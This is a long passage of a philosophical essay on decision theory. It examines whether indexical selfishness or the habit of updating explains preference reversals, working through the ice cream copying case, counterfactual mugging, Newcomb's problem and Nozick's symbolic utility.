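Supporters of FDT had often told Bentham's Bulldog that he might be the predictor's simulation, in which case taking one box would cause the predictor to leave the money for the real person. He replies first that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so anyone who is conscious knows she isn't the simulation. His second reply is that decision theory "generally assumes that you're self-interested." If he were the simulation, he would care about himself and not the real person, so he would have no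 reason to earn that person any money.

One commenter blamed indexically selfish values, arguing that they make every decision rule rather incoherent, including FDT. The commenter didn't have such values and, if simulated, would want the version outside to be happy too. The commenter added that if materialism is true, personal identity isn't well defined and selfishness is irrational. If you could tell that you were conscious and the simulation couldn't, that difference might affect what each of you chose, in which case the simulation would be a poor predictor.

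Bentham's Bulldog is right that the standard examples mostly describe agents who want money or freedom for themselves. But he explains utility in his introduction as the amount of whatever someone is trying to get, which could be a stranger's happiness. The commenter's claim that *every* decision rule has trouble with indexical selfishness is more surprising, and it needs an example that doesn't involve FDT.

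### One scoop or two

The ice cream case, in which one copy of a woman can have one scoop or give the other copy two, is such an example. Before the copying, she thinks that she is equally likely to end up as either of them. If she is indexically selfish, she expects:

- If the chooser takes: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 scoops
- If the chooser gives: ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 scoop

So she hopes the chooser will give, and she would trade up to half a scoop to make sure of it. Then one copy learns that she is the chooser. Taking is now worth one scoop to her and giving nothing, so she takes.

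Her decision theory is the same throughout. CDT and EDT agree at both times, because nobody has predicted her choice and the other copy has no decision to make. An agent who values both copies equally compares one scoop with two at both times, so she never changes her mind.

The selfish woman's preference changes when she learns which copy she is, and she may learn this some time after the copying. If both copies wake up in the dark and neither knows who will choose, each has an even chance of being the chooser, and each still hopes that the chooser will give.

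Dai used the same example years earlier, with units of pleasure instead of scoops, in the comments on *Where do selfish values come from?*. He concluded that an egoist who knew what was coming would want to turn herself into another kind of agent. This egoist therefore lacks *reflective consistency*, which an agent has if it would not choose to replace its own values or decision theory when given the chance. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* begins its list of open problems with the claim that indexical values in general lack reflective consistency.

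One researcher who replied to that list compared indexical selfishness to *hyperbolic discounting*, a pattern of impatience that psychologists use to explain why people keep pressing the snooze button. Suppose a man divides the value of a payment by 1 + 2t, where *t* is the number of weeks he has to wait. Today he prefers $100 now to $200 in a week, because $200 divided by 3 is about $67. But he prefers $200 in 53 weeks to $100 in 52 weeks, because they are worth about $1.87 and $0.95 to him. After a year, he will change his mind. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that exponential discounting removes this problem. With exponential discounting, he reduces a payment's value by the same percentage for every week of delay, so his preference between two payments a week apart doesn't depend on how far away they are.

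In both cases, versions of one person disagree about what to value, across time for the impatient man and across places for the woman. The researcher thought that rational agents should be able to settle such disagreements by negotiating with themselves. On this view, it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about your copies, so failing to care about them is irrational. The comparison helps the case against selfishness, because few people would blame someone's decision theory for their hitting the snooze button.

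### Three designs for a selfish agent

Dai's older post asks how someone could build a selfish agent, and lists three designs:

1. The agent's utility depends on its own perceptions. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent that maximises the reward it expects to perceive, works like this.
2. The agent has a fixed utility function over histories of the world, which contains a detailed description of the agent.
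3. The agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

Dai says that the first and third designs lack reflective consistency, and the ice cream case supports this. With the first design, the agent wants the chooser to give, but changes its mind if it finds that it will be tasting the chooser's ice cream. With the third, the agent values both copies until one observes that she is the chooser. That copy then stops caring about the other, who has observed something different, and takes the scoop.

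The second design avoids the reversal. Suppose the description fits the original woman but not her copy, each knows which she is, and each is equally likely to get the choice. The original takes one scoop for herself, while the copy gives the original two. The original gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5 scoops on average, and both choices are what she would have planned beforehand. But the copy then cares about someone else and not about herself. A commenter on Dai's list of problems suggested a similar arrangement, in which copies serve the original's interests, and thought it might still count as selfish in the everyday sense.

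Newborns lack the detailed description that the second design requires, but a reader told Dai that a pointer would be enough. A computer can store the position of a piece of data without storing a description of it, and that position picks out the right data as long as it stays on the same machine. This seems a good account of how a baby could care about itself while knowing almost nothing about itself. But if somebody duplicates the whole machine, each pointer picks out the data on its own machine, so the two copies of the woman disagree about the ice cream again.

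Dai expects that an AI with the third design would *freeze* its values. Acting on what it currently wants, it would turn itself into an agent with the second design so that its values stop changing. A human might think that letting observations alter her values was a mistake, and *rewind* them to what they were before. If she rewinds to before her first observation, she is no longer selfish. She could also keep her inconsistent way of deciding because she doesn't want one that feels alien to her. Dai doesn't choose between these options, and concludes only that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical problems as altruism.

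A chooser can make her selfish values consistent by freezing them once she knows who she is, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use reflective consistency against selfishness. She will want the single scoop from then on and have no reason to change again, but she will be no kinder to the other copy.

### A commitment that nobody made

Dai met a similar difficulty in the discussion of Bomb. He had argued that an indexically selfish agent who might be the simulation should take Right. Another LessWrong user pointed out that even this agent would prefer, before opening her eyes, to commit to taking Left. Perhaps Right seems correct only because she has failed to make a commitment that would have benefited her.

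Dai agreed that she would want to make the commitment. But he imagined her answering that she hadn't made one, and that given her selfish values it was rational for her to take Right. He wasn't sure how to reply, unless someone could show that her values were wrong. The other user accepted that taking Right would be rational for her.

The woman with the ice cream can defend herself in the same way. She can admit that an hour ago she would have paid to bind herself, and still eat the scoop. Bentham's Bulldog would probably support her, since he thinks a disposition can be worth having even if the acts it leads to are irrational. It is also unclear whether she neglected anything by not binding herself, because Dai remarks that people probably can't make such commitments truly binding without technology for modifying themselves.

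So reflective consistency gives a selfish person a reason to change her values only while she doesn't know which copy she is. Once she knows, a critic needs a different argument against selfishness.

### Parfit on self-interest

Derek Parfit, the philosopher behind the hitchhiker problem, spent much of his career on such arguments. In *Personal Identity and Rationality* (1982), he considers the view that the rational thing for each person to do is whatever will be best for that person. He notes that moralists who attack this view call it Egoism, while followers of Hume who attack it call it Prudence. In his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he calls it the self-interest theory.

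Parfit calls a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* if people who all successfully follow it achieve the aims it gives them less well than if none of them had followed it. The self-interest theory is self-defeating in this way in a prisoner's dilemma, where Twinky and her clone both do worse by confessing than if both had stayed silent.

Parfit doesn't treat this as a refutation of the self-interest theory, because that theory is about what is rational for an individual, and each prisoner does get a shorter sentence by following it than she would have got by staying silent. He thinks the charge does more damage to common-sense morality, which tells parents to put their own children first. Suppose each of two parents can either help her own child or give the other's child more help. If both put their own child first, both children are worse off. Since a morality is meant for everyone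 to follow, Parfit thinks common-sense morality fails in its own terms here. In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989), Adams strongly disagrees with both that claim and Parfit's general case for a more impersonal ethics.

In the twin case, collective self-defeat also depends on the decision theory, because selfish twins who follow EDT avoid it by staying silent. Parfit's first argument therefore can't show that selfishness, rather than the decision theory, is at fault.

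His second argument concerns personal identity. Imagine that surgeons move each half of a man's brain into a different body, and two people wake up with his memories and character. He can't be both of them, because they are two people, and there seems to be no reason to say he is one rather than the other. Yet Parfit thinks the man's prospects are much better than death, since he has everything he could want from survival, twice over. So identity can't be what matters. According to Steuwer's *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (2020), Parfit thinks what matters is *Relation R*, a combination of psychological connectedness and continuity that can have any cause.

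This helps the woman who is about to be copied, because relation R connects her to both of the people who will exist afterwards. If relation R is what she cares about, she should want one of them to give two scoops to the other, and she needn't ask which of them will be her.

The implications are less clear once there are two copies, because the chooser's later self will remember what she is thinking now and the other copy won't. But one of Parfit's stories suggests that this difference may not matter much. A machine on Earth creates a man's replica on Mars but damages the man's heart, so that he will die within days while the replica lives on. Parfit thinks this is about as good for the man as ordinary survival, though the replica will have no memory of his last few days. If so, a chooser who decides minutes after the copying should care about the other copy's future nearly as much as her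 own. She would have much less reason to if they had lived apart for twenty years.

Even then, she might accept everything Parfit says about identity and go on being selfish, using Relation R to decide which future people to be selfish about. Parfit reports that opponents of his view of identity often thought it would leave prudence without any basis, as Joseph Butler had argued against John Locke in the eighteenth century. He himself concludes only that a person need not be irrational if she cares less about a future self to whom she has weaker psychological connections. The commenter who called selfishness irrational needs a stronger claim, like the one in *Personal identity and the irrelevance of self-interest*, which argues from cases where identity seems to break down that nobody can rationally give special weight to her own interests. Steuwer, however, disputes the moral conclusions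 that Parfit drew from Relation R.

*Reasons and Persons* also has an argument that fits the comparison with impatience. According to the self-interest theory, a person should ignore whether a pain comes now or later but care a great deal about whether it is his own. A moralist can ask why it should matter whose pain it is if the timing doesn't matter. Someone who thinks that people should act on their present aims can ask why the timing shouldn't matter if it matters whose pain it is. Parfit thinks it is hard to answer both. An egoist who scolds people for snoozing their alarms faces this difficulty, because she objects to partiality toward the present while defending partiality toward oneself.

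### What "selfish" means to someone with copies

All of this assumes that we know what an indexically selfish person wants. Armstrong has already described two kinds of selfish buyer who would pay different prices for the same coupon, and he thinks the ambiguity is general. When he calls himself selfish, he means that he values the happiness of his future selves, whom he expects to form a single, slowly changing line through time. That definition is clear enough in a world without copying, but if the line divides, more than one account of what he wants fits the ordinary meaning of "selfish". Arguing about which is correct seems pointless to him.

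In the ice cream case, suppose that the copy who remains in the original body will choose, and that she will then care only about herself. Before the copying, the woman's preference depends on whom she regards as her future self.

| Whom she regards as her future self | Value if the chooser takes | Value if the chooser gives |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two, at even odds | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both of them | 1 | 2 |
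| Only the one in her original body | 1 | 0 |
| Neither of them | 0 | 0 |

Only the first two attitudes produce a reversal. A woman with the third attitude wants the chooser to take the scoop both before and after. The fourth attitude rests on the view that you survive if you have exactly one successor but not if you have two. Armstrong finds that view mildly ridiculous but accepts that it expresses clear preferences.

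Dai's claim about indexical values therefore seems too general. It applies to a selfish person who cares about everybody she might become, but stops caring about the others once she has become one of them. Armstrong makes the same complaint about CDT agents who value all their future versions but no other copies. Such an agent wants her duplicates to cooperate and value each other, but they will have her current values and end up as rivals. She could prevent this by following UDT, committing herself in advance, or valuing all copies equally.

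He also mentions someone who thinks she is a new person at every moment and doesn't value the people she is at other moments. She will soon be dead, but by her own values that isn't a problem, so she has no reason to change. Few people would regard her as a model of rationality just because she passes the test that an ordinary egoist fails.

### Values that people already have

Armstrong gives an evolutionary explanation for why selfishness is common. Genes spread when the bodies carrying them look after their own futures, because what a body does now affects its own future more than anyone else's. Even an identical twin, who carries the same genes, is harder to influence. Our ancestors never met copies of themselves, so evolution could give people a strong attachment to "me" without settling what that includes.

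One reader of Dai's older post wondered whether our values are really selfish, or whether we act on an unspoken, false assumption that other people's experiences are less real than our own. In the second case, our beliefs would be at fault, and neither our values nor our decision theory would need to change. The reader suspected that neuroscience alone couldn't settle the question, because deciding which description fits a person is partly a moral judgement.

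The fact that people are selfish doesn't show that they ought to be. Humeans have a better defence of selfishness, because they hold that an ultimate desire is irrational only if it conflicts with the person's other desires. The woman with the ice cream has no such conflict at any one time. Before she knows who she is, she ranks giving above taking, and afterwards she ranks taking above giving. To call her irrational, a critic has to add that a rational person's preferences should also be consistent over time. Someone who thinks that today's self and tomorrow's are separate decision-makers will reject that requirement. If we accept it, we have to apply it to unselfish people too.

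### Mugging a charity

In another reply to Dai's list, a commenter asked whether non-indexical values are just as inconsistent if the agent updates, meaning that she revises her probabilities when she learns something and then chooses by the new ones. A case in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) suggests that they are. Omega, a perfect predictor who never lies, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. You will never meet Omega again.

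Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and being someone who refuses has an expected value of zero. After the toss, paying just costs you $100. According to LessWrong's entry on UDT, followers of CDT and EDT both refuse when Omega asks, even though before the toss they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay. Agents built to Dai's first and third designs also refuse, which is why he originally called those designs inconsistent.

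So far this could be just another problem for selfish people, so suppose the agent is instead a charity's treasurer who wants only for the charity to have as much money as possible. On tails Omega asks for $100 of the charity's money, and on heads it would have given the charity $10,000. Omega can also predict her without running a simulation that she might be. Her utility function counts only the charity's money and has no term for "me", so it doesn't depend on who she is.

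The arithmetic is the same as before. Before the toss, she wants to be a person who pays, because that is worth an expected $4,950 to the charity. If she follows CDT or EDT and learns that the coin has landed tails, she keeps the $100. Her preference has reversed, like that of the woman with the ice cream, but selfishness can't explain the reversal.

A reader of Nesov's post described a more everyday case, which, unlike the treasurer's, involves a friendship and a possible debt. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two are left. You are out when its van arrives, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. One person replied that you owe him the money, and most of us would probably agree. But others pointed out that you have to go on living next door to Bob, and that he might have given you the prize without asking whether you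 would have repaid him for a losing ticket.

Some readers weren't convinced that the treasurer should plan to pay, even before the toss. One of them invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anybody who would have refused Omega. If the treasurer will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) to the charity and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*. She should plan to pay only if *p* is below about 33 per cent. This doesn't remove the reversal, because if she thinks No-mega is unlikely, she will still plan to pay Omega and then refuse.

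The LessWrong post *SUDT* treats another charity case, from a user called Psy-Kosh, as a type of counterfactual mugging. Ten people want a charity to get as much money as possible. A fair coin determines how many of them become deciders, with one on heads and nine on tails. If all the deciders say yes, the charity gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they all say no, it gets $700 either way, and if they disagree, it gets nothing. Before the toss, everyone can see that yes would bring the charity $550 on average and no would bring it $700.

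Now one of them learns that she is a decider. That is nine times as likely on tails as on heads, so she becomes 90 per cent confident that the coin landed tails. If she expects the other deciders to answer as she does, saying yes is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, and saying no is still worth $700. Every decider can reason this way however the coin lands, so they all say yes, and the charity gets $150 less on average than if they had ignored what they learned. *SUDT* defends the updateless answer of saying no.

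Schwarz has found a reversal that doesn't come from a change of values either. He calls a plan *rationally choosable* if an agent could rationally pick it from all the possible plans, and *rationally implementable* if she could rationally do what it requires at each step. An attractive form of CDT violates the plausible principle that every choosable plan is implementable, in a variant of a case by Arif Ahmed, which opens with a version of Newcomb's problem.

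Changing the treasurer's values doesn't seem likely to help, because she is already fully unselfish. She would pay if she also valued what the charity receives in the history where the coin landed heads, but money in a history that didn't happen feeds nobody. It seems more natural to blame her habit of updating and then choosing by the new probabilities, which a UDT agent doesn't have. The same explanation would work for the ice cream case, because the selfish woman changed her mind when she learned which copy she was. If she had chosen a policy beforehand and kept to it, she would have given away two scoops.

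A defender of updating can say that the treasurer is right to refuse, since the charity is $100 better off. That defense is less convincing in a symmetrical version proposed in a later discussion. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if it has predicted that the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. A treasurer who always pays makes $9,900 for her charity whether the coin lands heads or tails. A treasurer who follows CDT always refuses, because her payment can't affect a prediction Omega has already made, so her charity gets nothing. An EDT agent would probably pay, since paying on heads is good evidence that she would have paid on tails. A CDT agent who wanted the money for herself would miss out on the same $9,900 for the same reason.

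## Whether a change of values can answer Newcomb's problem

If Twinky comes to care enough about her clone, she can follow CDT and still stay silent. Caring more about others doesn't help in the same way in Newcomb's problem, where a kinder agent who follows CDT still takes both boxes. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) argues that the two cases are one problem, but a change of values works only in the first because of a difference between them that doesn't matter for Lewis's purpose.

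### A million for the other prisoner

Lewis replaces the prison sentences with the money from Newcomb's problem. His two prisoners, here called Ann and Ben, are in separate rooms, and each can take or leave a transparent box holding $1,000. Leaving the box earns a prisoner nothing but gives the other prisoner an opaque box containing a million dollars.

| | Ben takes his thousand | Ben leaves it |
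|---|---|---|
| Ann takes her thousand | Ann $1,000, Ben $1,000 | Ann $1,001,000, Ben $0 |
| Ann leaves it | Ann $0, Ben $1,001,000 | Ann $1,000,000, Ben $1,000,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and he sums up Ann's side of it in three conditions:

1. She can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. She may also get a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she will.
3. She gets the million if and only if Ben leaves his thousand.

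Newcomb's problem has the same first two conditions. The third replaces Ben's choice with a predictor's forecast that Ann will leave her thousand. Lewis argues that this difference is superficial. The forecast doesn't have to come before Ann's choice, as long as she can't affect it. Nobody has to make a forecast, provided that the million depends on a process whose result could support one. The obvious process is to put a replica of Ann in a replica of her situation and see what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, and it needn't be very accurate. Another person in the same situation is a rough replica, so Ben's choice can serve as the process.

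He concludes that people who take one box because the predictor is reliable, and people who cooperate because their partner is like them, hold "one opinion in two guises". He would take the thousand in both cases, no matter how reliable the predictor is or how alike the partners are. He replies to people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too far-fetched to teach us anything that prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life.

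All three conditions concern what Ann receives, and none includes the fact that Ben gets a million if and only if *Ann* leaves her thousand. A selfish Ann can ignore this fact. Lewis can too, because CDT and EDT already disagree about what a selfish Ann should do. But only this fact gives an unselfish Ann who follows CDT a reason to leave the money.

Let *w* again be the weight Ann gives to Ben's gains relative to her own. Leaving the box costs her $1,000 and gives Ben $1,000,000, whatever Ben does. Under CDT she should therefore leave it if 1,000,000*w* is greater than 1,000, that is, if *w* is above 0.001. Because these amounts are fixed, the right choice doesn't depend on what she expects Ben to do at any weight. With Twinky's prison sentences, there was a range of weights at which it depended on what she expected her clone to do.

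With the predictor back in Ben's place, nobody gains a million as a result of Ann leaving her thousand. There may be nobody else involved, since Lewis allows for a computer that sends a pulse of current to a machine that fills the box. Suppose Ann gives everything she earns to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, and cares only about the children who sleep under them. If she follows CDT, she still takes both boxes, because the charity then gets another $1,000 whether or not the opaque box contains a million.

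There are two exceptions. Ann might want the owner of the thousand dollars to keep it more than she wants the nets. Or she might think she could be the predictor's simulation, and leave the thousand dollars so that the real Ann finds a million. An agent could do the same with transparent boxes. From here on, I assume that Ann knows she is real and doesn't want the owner to keep the money more than she wants the nets.

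Schwarz's ideal agent follows CDT and cares about others. It would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but this doesn't trouble Schwarz, because he thinks this kind of situation practically never arises in worlds like ours. Despite appearances, this is compatible with what Lewis says about real life, because real prisoner's dilemmas involve other people who gain from an agent's restraint, so concern for others helps there. Newcomb's problem is therefore a weak objection to Schwarz's design. It is a stronger objection to anyone who thinks that selfishness explains all of CDT's strange recommendations, because an unselfish agent who follows CDT also takes both boxes.

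### Any taste for money will do

We can prove something more general. Let u(x) be the utility Ann gets from leaving with x dollars, and assume only that more money is always better by her lights. Let *p* be her probability that the opaque box is full. Under CDT, *p* is the same whichever option she considers, so:

- One box: p × u(1,000,000) + (1 − p) × u(0)
- Two boxes: p × u(1,001,000) + (1 − p) × u(1,000)

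Subtracting the first line from the second gives

p × [u(1,001,000) − u(1,000,000)] + (1 − p) × [u(1,000) − u(0)]

Both brackets are positive because more money is better, and *p* and 1 − *p* can't both be zero. The sum is positive for every value of *p*, so Ann takes both boxes.

The proof doesn't depend on what the money is for or how quickly its value declines. Suppose that Ann's utility is the square root of her winnings. Taking both boxes then gains her about 31.6 units of utility if the opaque box is empty and about half a unit if it is full, so she gains either way. If she has no use for anything beyond a million dollars, she gains nothing from the extra thousand when the opaque box is full, and two-boxing only weakly dominates. She will still take both unless she is certain that the million is there.

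An ascetic who wants as little money as possible is an exception. Under CDT he takes only the opaque box, since taking both would give him $1,000 more. A good predictor forecasts this and puts a million dollars in the box, so he ends up with money he doesn't want.

### Valuing the act

Ann can follow CDT and take one box if she values leaving the thousand for its own sake. Let that act be worth *v* to her, and let each dollar be worth one unit. Then one-boxing has an expected utility of 1,000,000*p* + *v* and two-boxing has an expected utility of 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. She takes one box if and only if *v* is greater than 1,000.

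Her values have to be fairly specific. If she merely dislikes the thought of profiting from greed, she can take both boxes and give the $1,000 to the first person she meets. She has to value leaving the $1,000 in its box more than the good she could do with the money.

This gives us a way to tell Ann's act-loving values from EDT. Let *r* be the predictor's accuracy and *M* the prize in the opaque box. If Ann follows EDT and cares only about money, she expects *rM* from one box and (1 − *r*)*M* + 1,000 from two. She takes one box if

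(2r − 1)M > 1,000

At the standard prize of $1 million, this is the familiar threshold of 0.5005. Lewis derives the same threshold for the average of two accuracies, because a predictor might be better at forecasting people who take the $1,000 than people who leave it. At a prize of $10,000, *r* has to be above 0.55. With a 99 per cent accurate predictor, the prize has to be more than about $1,020.

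The condition *v* > 1,000 doesn't depend on *r* or *M*. So if Ann follows CDT and values leaving the thousand at $1,500, she should still leave it even if the predictor guesses by tossing a coin or the prize is hardly worth having.

| Accuracy | Prize | EDT, wants only money | CDT, wants only money | CDT, values leaving the thousand at $1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $1,000,000 | One box | Both | One box |
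| 50% | $1,000,000 | Both | Both | One box |
| 99% | $1,010 | Both | Both | One box |

The test can't distinguish EDT from FDT. An FDT agent also takes both boxes when the predictor predicts by tossing a coin, and she switches at the same thresholds as an EDT agent if the predictor's accuracy comes from modelling how she decides.

It also depends on utility being proportional to dollars. Suppose Ann follows CDT, has the square-root utility function and values leaving the thousand at 10 units. She takes one box only if she is more than about 69 per cent confident that the opaque box is full. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, she can expect to leave the thousand, conclude that the opaque box is almost certainly full, and so leave the thousand. If the predictor tosses a fair coin, she is only 50 per cent confident and takes both boxes. Her choices in these two cases would look like an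 EDT agent's. An experimenter could avoid this by filling the boxes with tickets that each add the same chance of winning a single prize, because someone who maximises expected utility values each extra ticket equally.

A third explanation concerns Ann's beliefs. Schmidtz and Wright think that people one-box because they find it hard to accept that their choice has no influence on the box. Suppose Ann follows CDT and cares only about money, but thinks there is some probability *c* that her choice determines what is in the opaque box. One-boxing is then better if *cM* is greater than 1,000, where *M* is the prize. If the prize is a million, *c* only has to be just over one in a thousand. She would also switch to two boxes if the prize were small, and probably if the predictor's record were poor, since she would then have less reason to suspect that her choice affects the box.

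To remove the doubt, Schmidtz and Wright imagine that you are walking out with the opaque box under your arm when someone runs up and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. They see no controversy about whether to take it. A committed EDT agent might still disagree if the predictor had forecast her answer to this offer too. But the example makes it much harder to believe that accepting the bill could empty the box.

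### What an act stands for

A fixed *v* is a crude way to describe why leaving the thousand might matter to someone. Nozick proposes a richer account in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991), lectures that became the opening chapters of his book *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). Sometimes an act stands for something else that a person values, and she treats the act as having some of that thing's utility, which Nozick calls *symbolic utility*. A compulsive hand-washer may scrub because washing stands for being free of guilt. If a person doesn't value an act for itself, one sign that it is symbolic is that she persists despite strong evidence that it doesn't have its supposed effect.

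In a prisoner's dilemma, staying silent may symbolize being a cooperative person, while confessing may symbolize being rational and unswayed by sentiment. Nozick suspects that some two-boxers in Newcomb's problem care a great deal about being rational in this way. They know that two-boxers leave with less money, and reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality.

Adding a fixed bonus to every outcome of the symbolic act, as *v* does, would be simpler, but Nozick objects that what an act stands for depends on the whole payoff table. Silence stands for cooperation because another option dominates it and because both prisoners do better if both choose it. If we changed the alternatives or the other prisoner's payoffs, silence might not stand for anything. Symbolic utility also doesn't have to shrink in proportion to probability, since a one-in-ten chance of reaching a goal may not symbolise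 the goal at all.

He therefore gives it a separate term in what he calls an act's *decision-value*:

DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

CEU(A) and EEU(A) are the act's expected utilities according to CDT and EDT, and SU(A) is its symbolic utility. The three weights set how much each counts. Nozick first treats the weights on CDT and EDT as a person's confidence in each theory. He then makes the bolder claim that both theories identify legitimate reasons, so a rational person would give weight to both even if she had no doubts to hedge against.

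Nozick's evidence comes from changing the amount in the transparent box. If two-boxers fully trusted their argument, they would take both boxes for an extra dollar, or for a one-in-10,000 chance of an extra cent. If one-boxers fully trusted theirs and the predictor were 99 per cent accurate, they would leave anything up to $980,000 in the transparent box. He thinks few people would be comfortable doing either. He finds something similar in prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperation seems rational if mutual cooperation gives each player 1,000, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 1,001. It seems much less rational if mutual cooperation is only slightly better than mutual defection and a lone cooperator loses 200.

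The formula explains why people switch, but the weights it implies are peculiar. Leave symbolic utility out for now, let the other two weights add up to 1, and put *X* dollars in the transparent box. With a 99 per cent accurate predictor, one-boxing has a higher decision-value if

980,000 × We > X

With the usual $1,000 in the transparent box, a weight of just over 0.1 per cent on EDT is enough to favour one-boxing. So a person who takes both boxes for $1,000, but only one when the transparent box holds $1, must give EDT a weight between roughly one in a million and one in a thousand. Someone who gives EDT so little weight is hardly treating it as a source of legitimate reasons. Anyone who gives the two theories equal weight should take only the opaque box even when the transparent box holds up to $490,000. Nozick allows the weights to vary between kinds of decision, which would make the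 formula easier to fit to people's choices but harder to test. He says he would welcome a theory of how to set the weights.

Giving weight to EDT also affects decisions outside Newcomb's problem. In 1969 Nozick thought it absurd to avoid a career merely because the genes that draw people to it also cause a disease. By 1991 his formula gave some weight to the choice of career as evidence of having those genes, though a small weight may not change anyone's choice.

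If we put the symbolic term back, Ann takes one box when

We × (2r − 1)M + S > X

where *S* is the weighted symbolic advantage of leaving the money, in dollars. When the predictor tosses a coin, the first term is zero, so the largest *X* she will leave is a measure of *S*. But this works only if leaving the money means the same to her in that case. Nozick's own account gives us reason to doubt that, because a gesture of trust in an excellent predictor may look silly when the predictor is a coin.

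Nozick considers whether followers of CDT and EDT disagree about facts or about values. He answers that asking this presupposes that they share one formula and can differ only over the probabilities or utilities in it. If his own formula is right, they can also differ over the weights. Symbolic utility is then hard to classify as part of either Ann's values or her decision theory, since it comes from what she values but how much it counts depends on its weight in her decision rule.

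### How finely to divide outcomes

The accuracy test also assumes that the value Ann puts on leaving the thousand stays the same when the predictor or the prize changes. If she instead follows CDT and values leaving it at (2*r* − 1)*M* dollars, she will take one box whenever an EDT agent who wants only money would, so we cannot distinguish them by changing *r* or *M*. Conversely, an EDT agent who values taking both boxes for its own sake at more than $979,000 will take both in the standard case.

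If an outcome may include any feature of the choice that led to it, either theory can accommodate anything Ann does, and no case could refute any decision theory. Binmore's policy of putting every motive into the payoffs risks this result.

John Broome raised a similar worry in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He describes Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity. But Maurice can reply that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. He ranks the first above Rome and the second below mountaineering, so his preferences are no longer circular. If this reply is always available, transitivity doesn't rule out any pattern of preferences.

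Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Perhaps turning down a climb is cowardly, and Maurice can reasonably mind being a coward. Then staying at home after turning down a climb is a different outcome from staying at home otherwise, and his preferences are consistent. If the only difference were the colour of the ticket he turned down, his preferences would be inconsistent.

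The same question arises in the Allais paradox of 1953. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* discusses it alongside Newcomb's problem as a difficulty for Jeffrey's theory. Someone draws one of 100 tickets, and the prizes are as follows:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
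| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. But A and B pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A is the same as C, and B is the same as D. So no utility function over amounts of money can give both preferences.

We could blame expected utility theory, or we could redescribe the $0 in B as "nothing, after turning down a certain million". Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2. D then beats C, by 0.12 to 0.11. A beats B only if the redescribed outcome has a utility below −1, so the regret must lower utility by more than $1 million would raise it. Under Broome's restriction, we may use this explanation if it is rational to mind leaving with nothing after turning down a certain million. Nozick instead suggests that certainty has symbolic utility, and that this is why going from 90 to 100 per cent matters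 more to people than going from 80 to 90.

As in Newcomb's problem, changing the case can help test the explanation. Suppose the explanation is that people mind getting nothing when the other option would have paid a million. Someone who chooses D and sees ticket 1 come up is in that position too. If the regret lowers her utility to −1.5, D is worth only 0.105 when she knows she will see the ticket, and she should switch to C. If she still prefers D, her preferences need some other explanation, perhaps one specifically about certainty.

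Broome's restriction allows Ann some reasons for taking one box but probably not others. A person can sensibly care about being able to leave money alone, so a follower of CDT may count "a million, having left the thousand" as a separate outcome. It is much harder to explain why leaving the thousand should be worth $980,000 when the predictor is 99 per cent accurate and nothing when the predictor tosses a coin. With a good predictor, leaving the thousand is evidence of a million dollars, but the table already includes the million, and counting the evidence as a further reason to act concedes most of what EDT's followers say. A defender of CDT should therefore reject this redescription and accept that the theory recommends taking both boxes.

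Humeans may find it harder to reject. Broome aims his argument at moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. Under his restriction, we must judge which preferences are rational before we can check whether they are coherent, and moderate Humeans wanted to avoid such judgements. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) defends moderate Humeans. Standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already captures everything relevant to the agent, so it does not address whether the description is legitimate. That question belongs to a separate theory of representation, and a Humean can accept the need for such a theory without giving up moderate Humeanism.

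Others expect decision theory itself to settle how finely to divide outcomes. According to Buchak's (2009) review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Bermúdez thinks this is one of the questions the theory must answer, whether we use it to guide choices, assess them or explain them.

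## Experiments that separate values from ways of reasoning

When someone cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, we can't tell why from her choice alone. She may care what happens to the other player, or she may be selfish and treat her own choice as evidence of his. An experimenter can help distinguish these explanations by telling her the other player's move before she chooses.

Suppose a stranger takes the clone's place in Twinky's case, and Twinky learns that he has stayed silent. If she cares about him more than a ninth as much as about herself, she stays silent too. If she is selfish, she confesses, even if she follows EDT, because her choice is no longer evidence of his.

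| | Learns that he confessed | Learns that he stayed silent | Learns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, follows CDT | Confesses | Confesses | Confesses |
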